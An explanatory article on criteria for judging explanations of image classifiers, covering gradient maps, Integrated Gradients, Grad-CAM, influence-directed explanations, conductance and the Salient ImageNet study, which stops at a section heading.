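# Criteria for judging explanations of image classifiers: concept generality, feature isolation and class distinction

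## What an explanation of an image classifier is, and three questions to ask of it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "sports car" or "pelican". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) set by training on labelled pictures. The labels are often right, but a person can't tell why by reading the weights. An explanation method takes a trained network and produces a readable account of why it chose its label, usually a heatmap over the picture or a list of visual properties. Researchers have published many such methods since the early 2010s. Two of them can give conflicting accounts of the same decision, as *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out, so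 the explanations need testing too.

### From pixels to a class

A colour photograph enters the network as a block of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. In a convolutional network, the design behind most of the early work on explanation, the first layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into a grid called a feature map, which therefore has high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Each later layer does the same to the feature maps from the layer before, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between layers, the network usually replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given picture, and a unit is a single neuron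 or feature map in that layer.

The network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is small by today's measure but has the typical shape. It has 64 filters in the first layer and 256 in each later convolutional layer, then 4,096 neurons that each take input from the whole layer below, and at the end 1,000 outputs, one per class. These last numbers are the logits, the raw scores $S_c$ for each class $c$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A final formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

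$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to one, so the probability of "sports car" can rise either because its own logit rose or because the logits of other classes fell. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they generated pictures to represent a class. Anyone who explains a decision also has to choose which number to explain, and that number is called the quantity of interest.

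Most of this research uses images from ImageNet, a collection organised by the noun entries of WordNet, a lexical database of English. The benchmark subset has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, with an average of about 1,280, and another 50 images for validation.

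No class in the benchmark contains another (there is no "dog" alongside "whippet"), but many are closely related. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and "sports car" and "convertible" are separate classes. A network that has only learned to find dogs or cars will do badly. Each image also has a single class label, even if it shows other objects. A training image labelled "sports car" doesn't record that the car has wheels or a roof, or that either matters. If the network learns to use wheels to recognise sports cars, somebody has to discover that afterwards.

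### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a heatmap that gives each region of the image a share of the credit for a class score. The oldest and simplest kind starts from a thought about linear models. If the logit were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the weight on each pixel would tell us how much that pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one, and the gradient supplies the weights:

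$$M = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues compute the whole map with a single backward pass through the network, taking the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Sensitivity is different from credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example of the difference, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, a wheel in an image could get no credit because it is already so visible that slightly more of it wouldn't change the logit.

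Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, normally all black, and fades in the real image $x$ along a straight line. It averages the gradient over the whole journey and multiplies by how far each pixel travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network output being explained. In the toy example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is full credit. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, and computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. A drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no credit, however heavily the network relies on it. This is a problem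 when asking whether the network relies on black tyres.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, do not go all the way back to the pixels. They stop at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout but respond to more than edges. Each feature map $A^k$ gets a weight, the average gradient of the logit over the $Z$ cells of the map, and the heatmap is the weighted sum with its negative values cut off:

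$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The cut-off removes regions that count against the class, which probably belong to something else in the picture. For VGG, a standard ImageNet network of the time, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the method enlarges to cover the photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted Grad-CAM's maps to be "class-discriminative", meaning that a map should locate the class in question within the image. On a photo of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, an older gradient method called guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both classes, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one and the dog for the other, which is a real improvement. But they concede that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network picked "tiger cat" in particular, and they multiply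 it by the finer guided-backpropagation map to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. The word "discriminative" can blur the difference between locating the cat and finding what makes it a tiger cat.

### Concept explanations

An attribution map highlights pixels, but the viewer has to work out which property of them mattered. A bright patch over a wheel could be there because of the round shape, the chrome or the shadow underneath. Concept explanations instead attach a nameable property, called a concept, to something in a layer of the network. Dembinsky and colleagues place them halfway between explanations of one decision and explanations of the whole model. For example, a concept explanation can cover both whether stripes are present in one image and what role stripes play in the network's behaviour across all images.

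The simplest thing to name is a unit. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a technique that reveals the input patterns that excite an individual feature map, and a person could then judge what those patterns had in common. Network Dissection (2017) automated the naming. As *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) describes it, the method runs 63,305 images, with every pixel labelled, through a trained network and records how each feature map responds. If a unit's strong responses fall mainly on pixels labelled "wheel", the method names the unit "wheel". A collection of labelled images used this way is called a probe dataset.

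A combination of units can also represent a concept. A layer's activations form a list of numbers $z$, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction $v$ in that space gives each unit a weight, and the amount of the concept in an image is $z \cdot v = \sum_k v_k z_k$. To find a direction for "striped", a researcher can collect striped and plain pictures, record the activations for each, and fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups; $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary. A single unit is the case where only one weight is nonzero.

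A unit's name alone doesn't explain a decision. A unit may respond reliably to wheels while the logit for "sports car" hardly depends on it. A second measurement has to connect the unit to the output, such as a gradient or a test with the unit switched off. In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two, using Grad-CAM weights to pick the important units and names from Network Dissection to turn those units into a textual explanation. Such an explanation can fail because a unit is badly named or because the unit doesn't matter to the output, and either can happen without the other.

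### Three questions

What should a good explanation of either kind do? Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, claimed three abilities for a method of their own, and the three serve well as criteria for any method. Does a concept found on some images play the same role on other images? (Concept generality.) Does the explanation single out the separate features the network relies on, and no others? (Feature isolation.) Does it show what makes the network choose one class over another? (Class distinction.)

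An invented example helps show that these demands are separate. A network classifies a photograph of a red sports car with a hard roof on a racetrack, and the network is so simple that each part of the image adds a known amount to each logit. Leino and colleagues used the same pair of classes, but the numbers here are invented.

| Part of the image | Adds to "sports car" | Adds to "convertible" | Difference |
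|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bodywork | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Roof | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Racetrack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 12 | 11 | +1 |

If all other logits are negligible, the softmax gives about 73% for "sports car" and 27% for "convertible". A heatmap that covers the whole car and leaves the track dark correctly explains "car", since every point of the score comes from the car. But it is useless for explaining "sports car and not convertible", because a map for "convertible" would cover the same pixels. The roof contributes least of the three parts to the "sports car" logit and most to the difference between the two logits. A method that explains the single logit will therefore understate the roof's role in distinguishing the classes, even if the method works perfectly. Showing that role requires changing the quantity of interest, for example to the difference between the two logits.

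The whole-car map also lumps its features together, so it fails on more than one count. Another explanation could fail on only one. Suppose it lists a wheel unit, a bodywork unit and a roof unit in order of their contribution to the "sports car" logit, and each unit responds to its part in every car photograph. The concepts are general and the features are separate, but a reader would conclude that the wheels decided the classification.

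Or suppose the explanation is about the difference between the two classes, and it correctly points to the roof and to a unit that responds there. On this photo, it isolates a feature and tells the classes apart. But if the "roof" unit also responds to park benches and the edges of tables in other pictures, its name fits what it responds to in this photo but not in general.

A third explanation might be a single direction in a late layer along which every sports car in the collection scores high and every convertible scores low. This explanation is general and separates the classes, but the direction mixes the roof with low bodywork and with racetracks, which are common in photographs of sports cars. It therefore can't show that the track contributes nothing. Each of these three explanations satisfies two criteria and fails the other, so meeting any two does not guarantee the third.

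### Looking right and being right

Unlike the invented network, real networks don't come with a table of correct answers. We can inspect every weight, but the weights aren't sorted by concept, such as wheels or roofs, and we have no independent record of why the network gave its answer to check an explanation against. Dembinsky and colleagues count this missing ground truth among the main obstacles to evaluation. Very often, people have just looked at a few heatmaps and judged whether they seemed sensible.

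Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness (many writers say fidelity), which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction, under which an explanation can have either property without the other. Faithfulness also comes in degrees.

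When a real network classifies the photograph of the car on the racetrack, a heatmap over the car could be right, because the network relied on the car, or wrong, because it relied on the track. A heatmap over the track is ambiguous in the same way. The network may have used the track as a spurious feature, something that often appears with the object without being part of it, or it may have relied on the car and the explanation method failed. The viewer sees only the map, so they can't tell which happened. A flawed network with a flawed map is the dangerous combination, because the map highlights the car just as it would if both were working correctly.

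A minimal check is whether the explanation depends on the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2018 that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers. Such a method might still produce a map that neatly traces the outline of the car.

A more systematic approach is to have people mark the relevant region and score each map by its overlap with the marks. Tests against a supposedly known answer, from human annotation or synthetic data, are the most common kind in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 references. But human marks record what a person would use, which may not be what the network uses. A faithful map of a network that relies on backgrounds will score badly, and a blob in the middle of every picture can score well, since the object is usually there. Sundararajan and colleagues mention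 a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf underneath. The leaf is outside the box around the butterfly, but it may well have helped the network classify the image.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured how far the plausibility of an explanation can diverge from the behaviour of the network. They pasted items of clothing onto small photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, that matched the correct class up to 95% of the time. Networks trained on these pictures used the shortcut and lost accuracy when it was randomised. They then retrained the networks with a penalty that pushed the gradient map towards the outline of the clothing. The share of attribution inside the outline rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at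 most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything but the clothing blanked out raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the plausibility of the maps less.

Faithfulness did not reliably improve with either. In one setting with the coloured square, a combination of these training methods improved accuracy and moved the maps onto the clothing, but made the maps less faithful by a measure based on removing parts of the image. The explanations had apparently changed more than the network had. The pictures are synthetic and much simpler than ImageNet, and the training acted directly on the maps, which is unusual. Still, the experiment shows that a better-looking map does not necessarily reflect a better-behaved network.

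Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the image from faults in the network or in the explanation method. Axioms such as completeness exclude some methods but leave room for disagreement. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival method from the theory of cost-sharing gives half to each input. Both sets of credits add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain properties, but counterexamples were later found. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and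 proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

That leaves indirect tests, in which a researcher changes the image, the network or the question and checks whether the explanation fits what happens. There are many such tests. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, 18 of which directly target faithfulness, and found that few have a threshold for a good score. Research on language models has the same problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

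## Influence-directed explanations put to all three tests on ImageNet

Leino and colleagues claimed all three abilities for their "influence-directed explanations", which they tested in 2018 on VGG16, a 16-layer VGG network. They first measure how strongly each unit in a layer influences the output, then use existing visualisation techniques to see what the most influential units respond to. Their evidence is weaker for each successive criterion.

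### Measuring a unit's influence

The measure needs a slice, a quantity of interest and a distribution of interest. A slice is a cut through the network at some layer. The part below the cut, $h$, turns an image $x$ into the activations $z = h(x)$. The part above, $g$, turns those activations into the quantity of interest, so the whole computation is $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The distribution of interest, $P$, determines which images the explanation covers. The influence of unit $j$ is the partial derivative of $g$ with respect to that unit's activation, averaged over those images:

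$$\text{influence}_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ drawn from $P$. Influence is the average rate at which the quantity of interest rises as the unit's activation rises.

If $P$ contains a single image and the cut is at the pixels, the formula gives the plain gradient. If $P$ covers all photographs of cats, the formula describes how the network treats the class. If $P$ is spread evenly along the line from a black image to the real one, the formula gives Integrated Gradients without its last step, which multiplies by how much each input changes along that line. Leaving out this step later caused an argument.

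An invented example shows how influence differs from activation. Suppose the layer at the cut has only two units, one for wheels and one for roofs, and the rest of the network computes the "sports car" score as $g(z) = 0.5\,z_{\text{wheel}} + 2\,z_{\text{roof}}$. On one photograph, the wheel unit's activation is 10 and the roof unit's is 1. The wheel unit is ten times as active, but the roof unit has four times the influence, 2 compared with 0.5.

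The derivatives in this example are the same on every image, so the choice of $P$ makes no difference. The choice would matter if the score stopped rising once the roof unit passed 3. The unit's influence would then be zero on photographs where it is already past 3, and if those made up half the class, the class average would drop to 1. A unit's average influence can also be zero even though the unit matters on every image, if it raises the score on half of them and lowers it equally strongly on the other half.

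### What the axioms settle

Leino and colleagues justify the formula with five axioms. The first three concern inputs:

- In a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient (linear agreement).
- If two models have the same partial derivative for an input at every point that $P$ can produce, the input has the same influence in both (distributional marginality).
- If $P$ is a mixture of distributions, the influence is the same mixture of the separate influences (distribution linearity).

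The averaged derivative is the only measure that satisfies linear agreement, marginality and distribution linearity. At any single point, some linear model has the same slope as the network. Linear agreement determines the influence in that linear model, marginality implies that the network has the same influence at that point, and distribution linearity extends the result from single points to averages.

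Two more axioms extend the result to units inside the network. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on where the rest of the network is cut, provided that the unit computes the same thing and the output depends on it in the same way. Preprocessing requires that a unit that always reproduces an input have the same influence that the input would have.

The theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms. The first axiom, linear agreement, requires the wheel unit's influence in the two-unit network to be 0.5. Someone who wants influence to measure how many points the unit added to the score would reject this axiom, because that number is 5, the coefficient times the activation. So the theorem can't settle whether an explanation should report slopes or shares of the score.

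A network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike any it was trained on, and the distributional marginality axiom prevents that behaviour from affecting the explanation. The usual form of Integrated Gradients does not prevent this, because it uses dimmed images between black and the photograph, which may be unlike any in the training set.

### Do the same units matter across a class?

To test concept generality, Leino and colleagues took images from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes and ranked the 4,096 units of VGG16's first fully connected layer by influence. They then set the units to zero one by one, most influential first, and plotted the output for the predicted class, which falls faster when the ranking is better. They plotted the same curve for pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, which had done better than the comparable pixel methods they tried.

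Each ranking comes in two versions. The "Individual" curves use a new ranking for every image, while the "Mean" curves use one ranking for the whole class, based on the average over its images. If the units that matter in one photograph of a pelican also matter in others, the class ranking should do almost as well as the individual ones.

The class ranking did about as well as the individual ranking for units, where the two curves lie close together, but clearly worse for pixels. Removing units also lowered the output faster than removing pixels. Leino and colleagues conclude that the units they identified are relevant across the class and that pixel explanations do not generalise beyond a single picture.

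A class-averaged pixel ranking could only do well if every photograph had the same layout, as passport photos do. A pixel is a fixed position in the frame, but the pelican may be on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next, so the average of many pixel maps will be something like a blob in the middle. A unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole frame and can respond to a beak in many different places. The poor result for pixels was therefore almost guaranteed, and it is weak evidence about whether influence is a good measure. The steeper fall for units is also hard to interpret, because a removed pixel leaves neighbours with nearly the same information.

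The small gap between the two unit curves is the more informative result. A comparison with another ranking of the same units, such as by average activation, would make it stronger, since that ranking might also carry over well from image to image. The paper also doesn't mention using separate images for the class average and the curves. The result concerns a unit's effect on one class's output. The curves don't show whether the unit responds to anything a person could name, or whether it plays the same role in pictures of other classes.

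### Experts made from a few units

To test feature isolation, Leino and colleagues reversed the procedure, keeping the influential units and zeroing the rest. They measured each unit's influence on the output for one class, averaged over that class's images. They then kept a certain number of units with the strongest positive influence and a certain number with the strongest negative influence. The reduced network answers "yes" to an image if the class scores highest and "no" otherwise. They call it an expert if it finds more of the class's images than the full network does, at comparable or better precision.

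Recall is the share of the class's images that get a "yes", and precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Precision was 1.0 throughout the comparison below, so only recall varies. The last column is for experts made from the units with the highest average activation.

| Class | Full network | Influence-based expert | Activation-based expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
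| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

The best experts needed about a quarter of the layer's units or fewer, and Leino and colleagues report that as few as 1% of the units can match the full network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and with about 1% they identified no images of the class. This is good evidence that a highly active unit can have little effect on the output.

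A parameter sweep determined how many units to keep. The published version by Leino and colleagues reports the whole sweep for one class, which tries 12 numbers of positive units and 13 of negative units, for 156 settings. The paper scores each setting by F1, which combines precision and recall. The full layer scores .685, and the best setting, 512 units of each kind, scores .944. Sixteen positive units alone, 0.4% of the layer, score .759, so the claim about 1% holds for this class.

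For the comparison of the five classes, the paper reports recall at the setting where it was highest. The best of 156 results will usually look better than the same setting would on new images, and the paper doesn't mention using a separate set of images to choose the setting. Chainsaw's rise from .14 to .71 is too large for selection alone to explain, but park bench's rise from .52 to .71 is less secure. The advantage over activation is harder to dismiss, because the activation column also shows the best recall found.

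Sixteen of the 156 settings in the sweep have exactly the same F1, .648, and all sixteen keep hundreds of positive units and few or no negative ones. An expert would get this score by answering "yes" to every picture if about 48% of the test pictures belonged to the class. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Leino and colleagues don't give the make-up of their test set. If it is right, a precision of 1.0 was much easier to reach than it would have been on the full validation set, where each class makes up one image in a thousand.

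An expert can also outperform the full network because it has lost information about other classes. The full network misses a chainsaw whenever any of the other 999 classes scores higher. Zeroing thousands of units removes much of the support for those classes, so "chainsaw" scores highest more often. The remaining units are clearly enough to recognise the class, but this doesn't show that the full network relied on them alone. Zeroing also produces activations that may never have occurred in training, which is a general objection to removal tests. In addition, a block of 1,024 units is not a list of separate features.

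Leino and colleagues use a picture as evidence for separate features. They took a photograph that VGG16 classifies as "sports car" and found the two most influential units in conv4_1, a convolutional layer in the middle of the network. They then measured how strongly each pixel influenced each unit and scaled the photograph's pixels accordingly. One unit highlighted a wheel and the other the side of the car, while an ordinary gradient map was more diffuse. This separation is partly due to the architecture, because a unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a limited patch of the image and can't highlight the whole car. Still, the two units let a viewer consider two parts separately, which a single map over the car does not.

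### Sports car against convertible

To explain why the network chose one class over another, Leino and colleagues switch to a comparative quantity of interest, the output for one class minus the output for the other, $f_i - f_j$. They keep the formula for influence, which now ranks the units by their effect on this difference.

The paper tests class distinction on "sports car" and "convertible", again at conv4_1. For photographs that VGG16 labels as sports cars, it renders what the most influential feature map responded to, which in most of the photographs was the top of the car. A separate example with the two most influential units also highlights the hard top. The renderings leave out the wheels and bodywork, which both classes share. This matches the invented table of car parts, where the roof distinguished the two classes.

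This result is the weakest evidence of the three. The paper gives no score for it, and the closest it comes to a count is "in most instances". A reader who expects the roof to matter will see a highlighted roof as confirmation, but a network that distinguished the classes by the racetrack or paintwork could also have a unit that responds near the roof. Simple checks would have helped, such as switching off the unit, or others that respond to the same area, to see whether "sports car" turns into "convertible". Later contrastive methods quantify such claims.

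Leino and colleagues define both the single-class quantity and the comparative one on softmax probabilities. If the network is in doubt only between two classes, their probabilities add up to one, and $P_1 - P_2 = 2P_1 - 1$. The difference then rises and falls with $P_1$, so the two quantities rank the units identically. On such an image a comparative explanation adds nothing, because the probability of "sports car" is already a comparison with "convertible". With logits, the two quantities can rank the units differently even on such an image. The clean contrast between a wheel in one explanation and a roof in the other therefore requires either that other classes have a share of the probability or that logits are used.

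### Must the scores add up?

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) objected to influence itself as a measure. They extended Integrated Gradients to units inside the network with a measure called conductance, which is the amount of Integrated Gradients credit that passes through a unit on its way from the pixels to the output. Like Integrated Gradients, conductance satisfies completeness, so the conductances in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

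Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler way to write conductance, which also shows how close it is to influence. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 as the image fades in from the baseline, and let $y$ be the unit's activation along the way:

$$\text{influence} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,dt \qquad\qquad \text{conductance} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt$$

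The extra factor is the rate at which the activation changes. In the two-unit network, with a baseline that leaves both units at zero, the score of 7 splits into a conductance of 5 for the wheel unit and 2 for the roof unit. The wheel unit therefore ranks first by conductance, although the roof unit ranks first by influence.

In the sharpest example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a single unit computes $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$, so the output goes from 0 to −1 when the input goes from 0 to 1. The unit's influence is +1, and they call it "highly undesirable" that this disagrees in sign with the output. Conductance gives −1. But +1 is correct as a slope, because the output rises when the unit's activation rises, and −1 is correct as a contribution, because the unit's activation of −1 accounts for all of the output. The two methods measure different things, so the example alone doesn't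 show that either is wrong.

Leino and colleagues gave essentially this reply. In their terms, attribution measures credit and influence measures sensitivity, and they saw no reason why a measure of sensitivity should satisfy completeness. They added that completeness isn't essential even for attribution, citing Straffin's analysis of two indices of voting power in cooperative game theory. Only one of the indices satisfies completeness, and which one is appropriate depends on how independently the voters act. They suspected that influence and attribution would have complementary uses.

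The measurements by Dhamdhere and colleagues are harder to rebut. They ranked the filters (their term for feature maps) of a GoogLeNet network by conductance, influence and activation on 100 ImageNet validation images. They then switched off the top ten filters under each measure one by one and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. The correlation with this drop was .79 for conductance, .487 for influence and .07 for activation. When they removed filters in order of conductance, 3.7 on average were enough to change the prediction. Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

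Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested whether the top filters characterise a class, which bears on concept generality. They picked filters by their total importance over 30 images per class and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters to tell five classes apart. Over four such sets of classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy on new images, compared with 48.5% for influence. With 20 filters, accuracy was 87.8% for conductance and 72.5% for influence. Influence did slightly better with 15 filters on a set of five water vessels, but it generally trailed. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, the correlation between influence and the effect of removal was negative, at −.43, compared with .88 for conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the missing scale factors, one of which was mostly negative in that network.

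These tests all used the version of influence that averages along the line from a baseline to the image, and did not include the class averages that Leino and colleagues used for their experts. Switching a unit off measures its contribution to the output, while influence is a slope, so the two may well rank units differently. In the two-unit network, zeroing the wheel unit lowers the output by 5 points and zeroing the roof unit lowers it by 2, but influence ranks them in the opposite order. The same mismatch affects the validation by Leino and colleagues, who defended influence as a measure of sensitivity but tested it with removal curves and experts that also depend on setting units to zero.

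The evidence suggests that the advantage of conductance comes from taking the size of the activation into account, rather than from adding up correctly (completeness). In the same GoogLeNet experiment, the gradient multiplied by the activation had a correlation of .92, higher than conductance, although it does not satisfy completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider that figure partly an artefact, because removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient.

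Shrikumar and colleagues ran a related test on a network for handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of the units in a layer to their baseline activations and measured the error in each method's prediction of the resulting change in output. Conductance and DeepLIFT, an earlier method, both satisfy completeness, but in the second convolutional layer conductance had an average error of about 256 and DeepLIFT 146. The gradient times the change in activation, which has no completeness guarantee, had an average error of about 255, nearly the same as conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that these two methods may not perform similarly elsewhere, since a gradient taken at one point fails when the output has levelled off.

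A later theoretical result gives the defenders of slopes some support. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for networks of reasonable size, scores from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds when one input feature changes near a given example. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, so a positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature is irrelevant.

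This is because a complete method has to account for everything between the baseline and the example. A flexible network can behave in almost any way near the example and offset that behavior further away, so the total stays the same. The plain gradient ignores the baseline, so it is reliable for very small changes, while the complete methods are not. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times on altered inputs. Their theorems cover input features, not hidden units, but the same problem plausibly applies to conductance because it also depends on a path from a distant baseline.

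It therefore makes sense to require completeness of an explanation meant to divide up a score, but not of one meant to predict the effect of a small change. In the published results, conductance is better at finding the units whose removal changes an ImageNet prediction.

### Later uses, including language models

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), an early application, uses experts to repair classifiers whose predictions lean towards a dominant class. It identifies features that are only weakly related to the class as a likely cause of the bias. It uses influence to choose which features to remove, looking for the cut-off that lowers the bias most without harming accuracy. This amounts to selecting the expert for the dominant class.

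The comparative quantity is well suited to grammar. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) studies how a network that reads a sentence word by word picks "run" and not "runs" after "the boys". The quantity of interest is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. For the distribution, the paper averages the singular and plural versions of the subject into a number-neutral word and moves from there to the real one. Only the subject's grammatical number changes along the way, and it is hard to construct an equally clean contrast for an image feature such as the roof of a car.

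They then multiplied influence by the distance from the neutral word, so their scores satisfy completeness. Leino co-authored this work two years after the paper that had questioned the need for completeness. They also split the total into separate paths through the network and found that one path consistently carried more positive credit than any other. To check this, they fixed the rest of the network at its average activations rather than at zero, which would have disabled the network's gates. On sentences with another noun between subject and verb, the intact model was right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 70% with only the subject's main path left running, and 51%, about chance, with everything except that path. The sports car experiment has no comparable test.

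A second paper from the same group, *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), compared plain influence with conductance on BERT, a transformer. The group selected a few internal nodes per sentence, set the others to zero and measured how often the network still chose correctly between two answers. Across seven grammar and sentiment tasks, accuracy was 49% to 71% with nodes chosen by influence, 52% to 60% with randomly chosen nodes and 71% to 95% with nodes chosen by conductance. The group's new method, which follows influence through a sequence of nodes, gave 96% or more. That method reduces to conductance when there is only one internal node.

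## Whether a unit's meaning holds beyond the images used to name it (Salient ImageNet)

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used paid crowd workers to check, on a large scale, whether a unit named from a few photographs responds to the same thing in others. Leino and colleagues ranked units by their effect on a class but didn't check this. Singla and Feizi wanted to find classes that a network recognises by things outside the object, such as the fingers in photographs labelled "band aid". Marking every finger in more than a million training images by hand would be impractical. A unit that responds to fingers could mark them automatically, but only if it also responds to fingers in photographs nobody has inspected.

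Salient ImageNet calls a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear alongside it. An earlier definition called a feature spurious if removing it left the label unchanged. This failed in a trial because workers marked dogs' limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable when its legs are out of view. The final labels therefore record whether a feature is part of the object, not whether it is needed to recognise the object.

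### Five images per unit

The units come from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, after adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes calculated to make it fail, until such changes no longer have much effect. The units of the resulting "robust" network are easier to interpret. Altering a photograph to raise one unit's activation mostly produces noise in an ordinary network, but in a robust network it visibly adds more of whatever the unit responds to.

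The last layer before the logits has 2,048 units. Each logit is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant, so it is easy to calculate how much unit $j$ contributes to class $i$ on average:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's mean activation over the training images that the robust network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects the unit to the class's logit. The weight alone is the unit's influence, or mean gradient. Multiplying it by the mean activation gives the unit's contribution to the score.

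For each class, Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units. For each of these units, they took the five images that activated it most among those the network had assigned to the class. Five workers saw these images, heatmaps of the unit's response, versions of the images altered to amplify that response, and a description of the class. They decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit was labeled a core feature if a majority of workers chose the main object, and a spurious one if a majority chose either of the other two answers. In their written reasons, the workers mentioned the "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones only 29 times, so the labels mostly reflect how people read heatmaps.

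To limit the cost, the study covered 232 classes, chosen from those on which a standard and a robust ResNet-50 had performed best or worst. With five units per class, that gave 1,160 class-unit pairs, of which the workers labelled 1,000 core and 160 spurious. The spurious pairs came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth most important units, so a search beyond the top five would probably have found more.

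Some labels are decided by a margin of one vote. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows the answers for one unit and the class "Alpine ibex", a wild goat. Three workers thought the heatmap focused on the background or a separate object, and two thought it focused on the animal.

### From five images to 65, and then to 260

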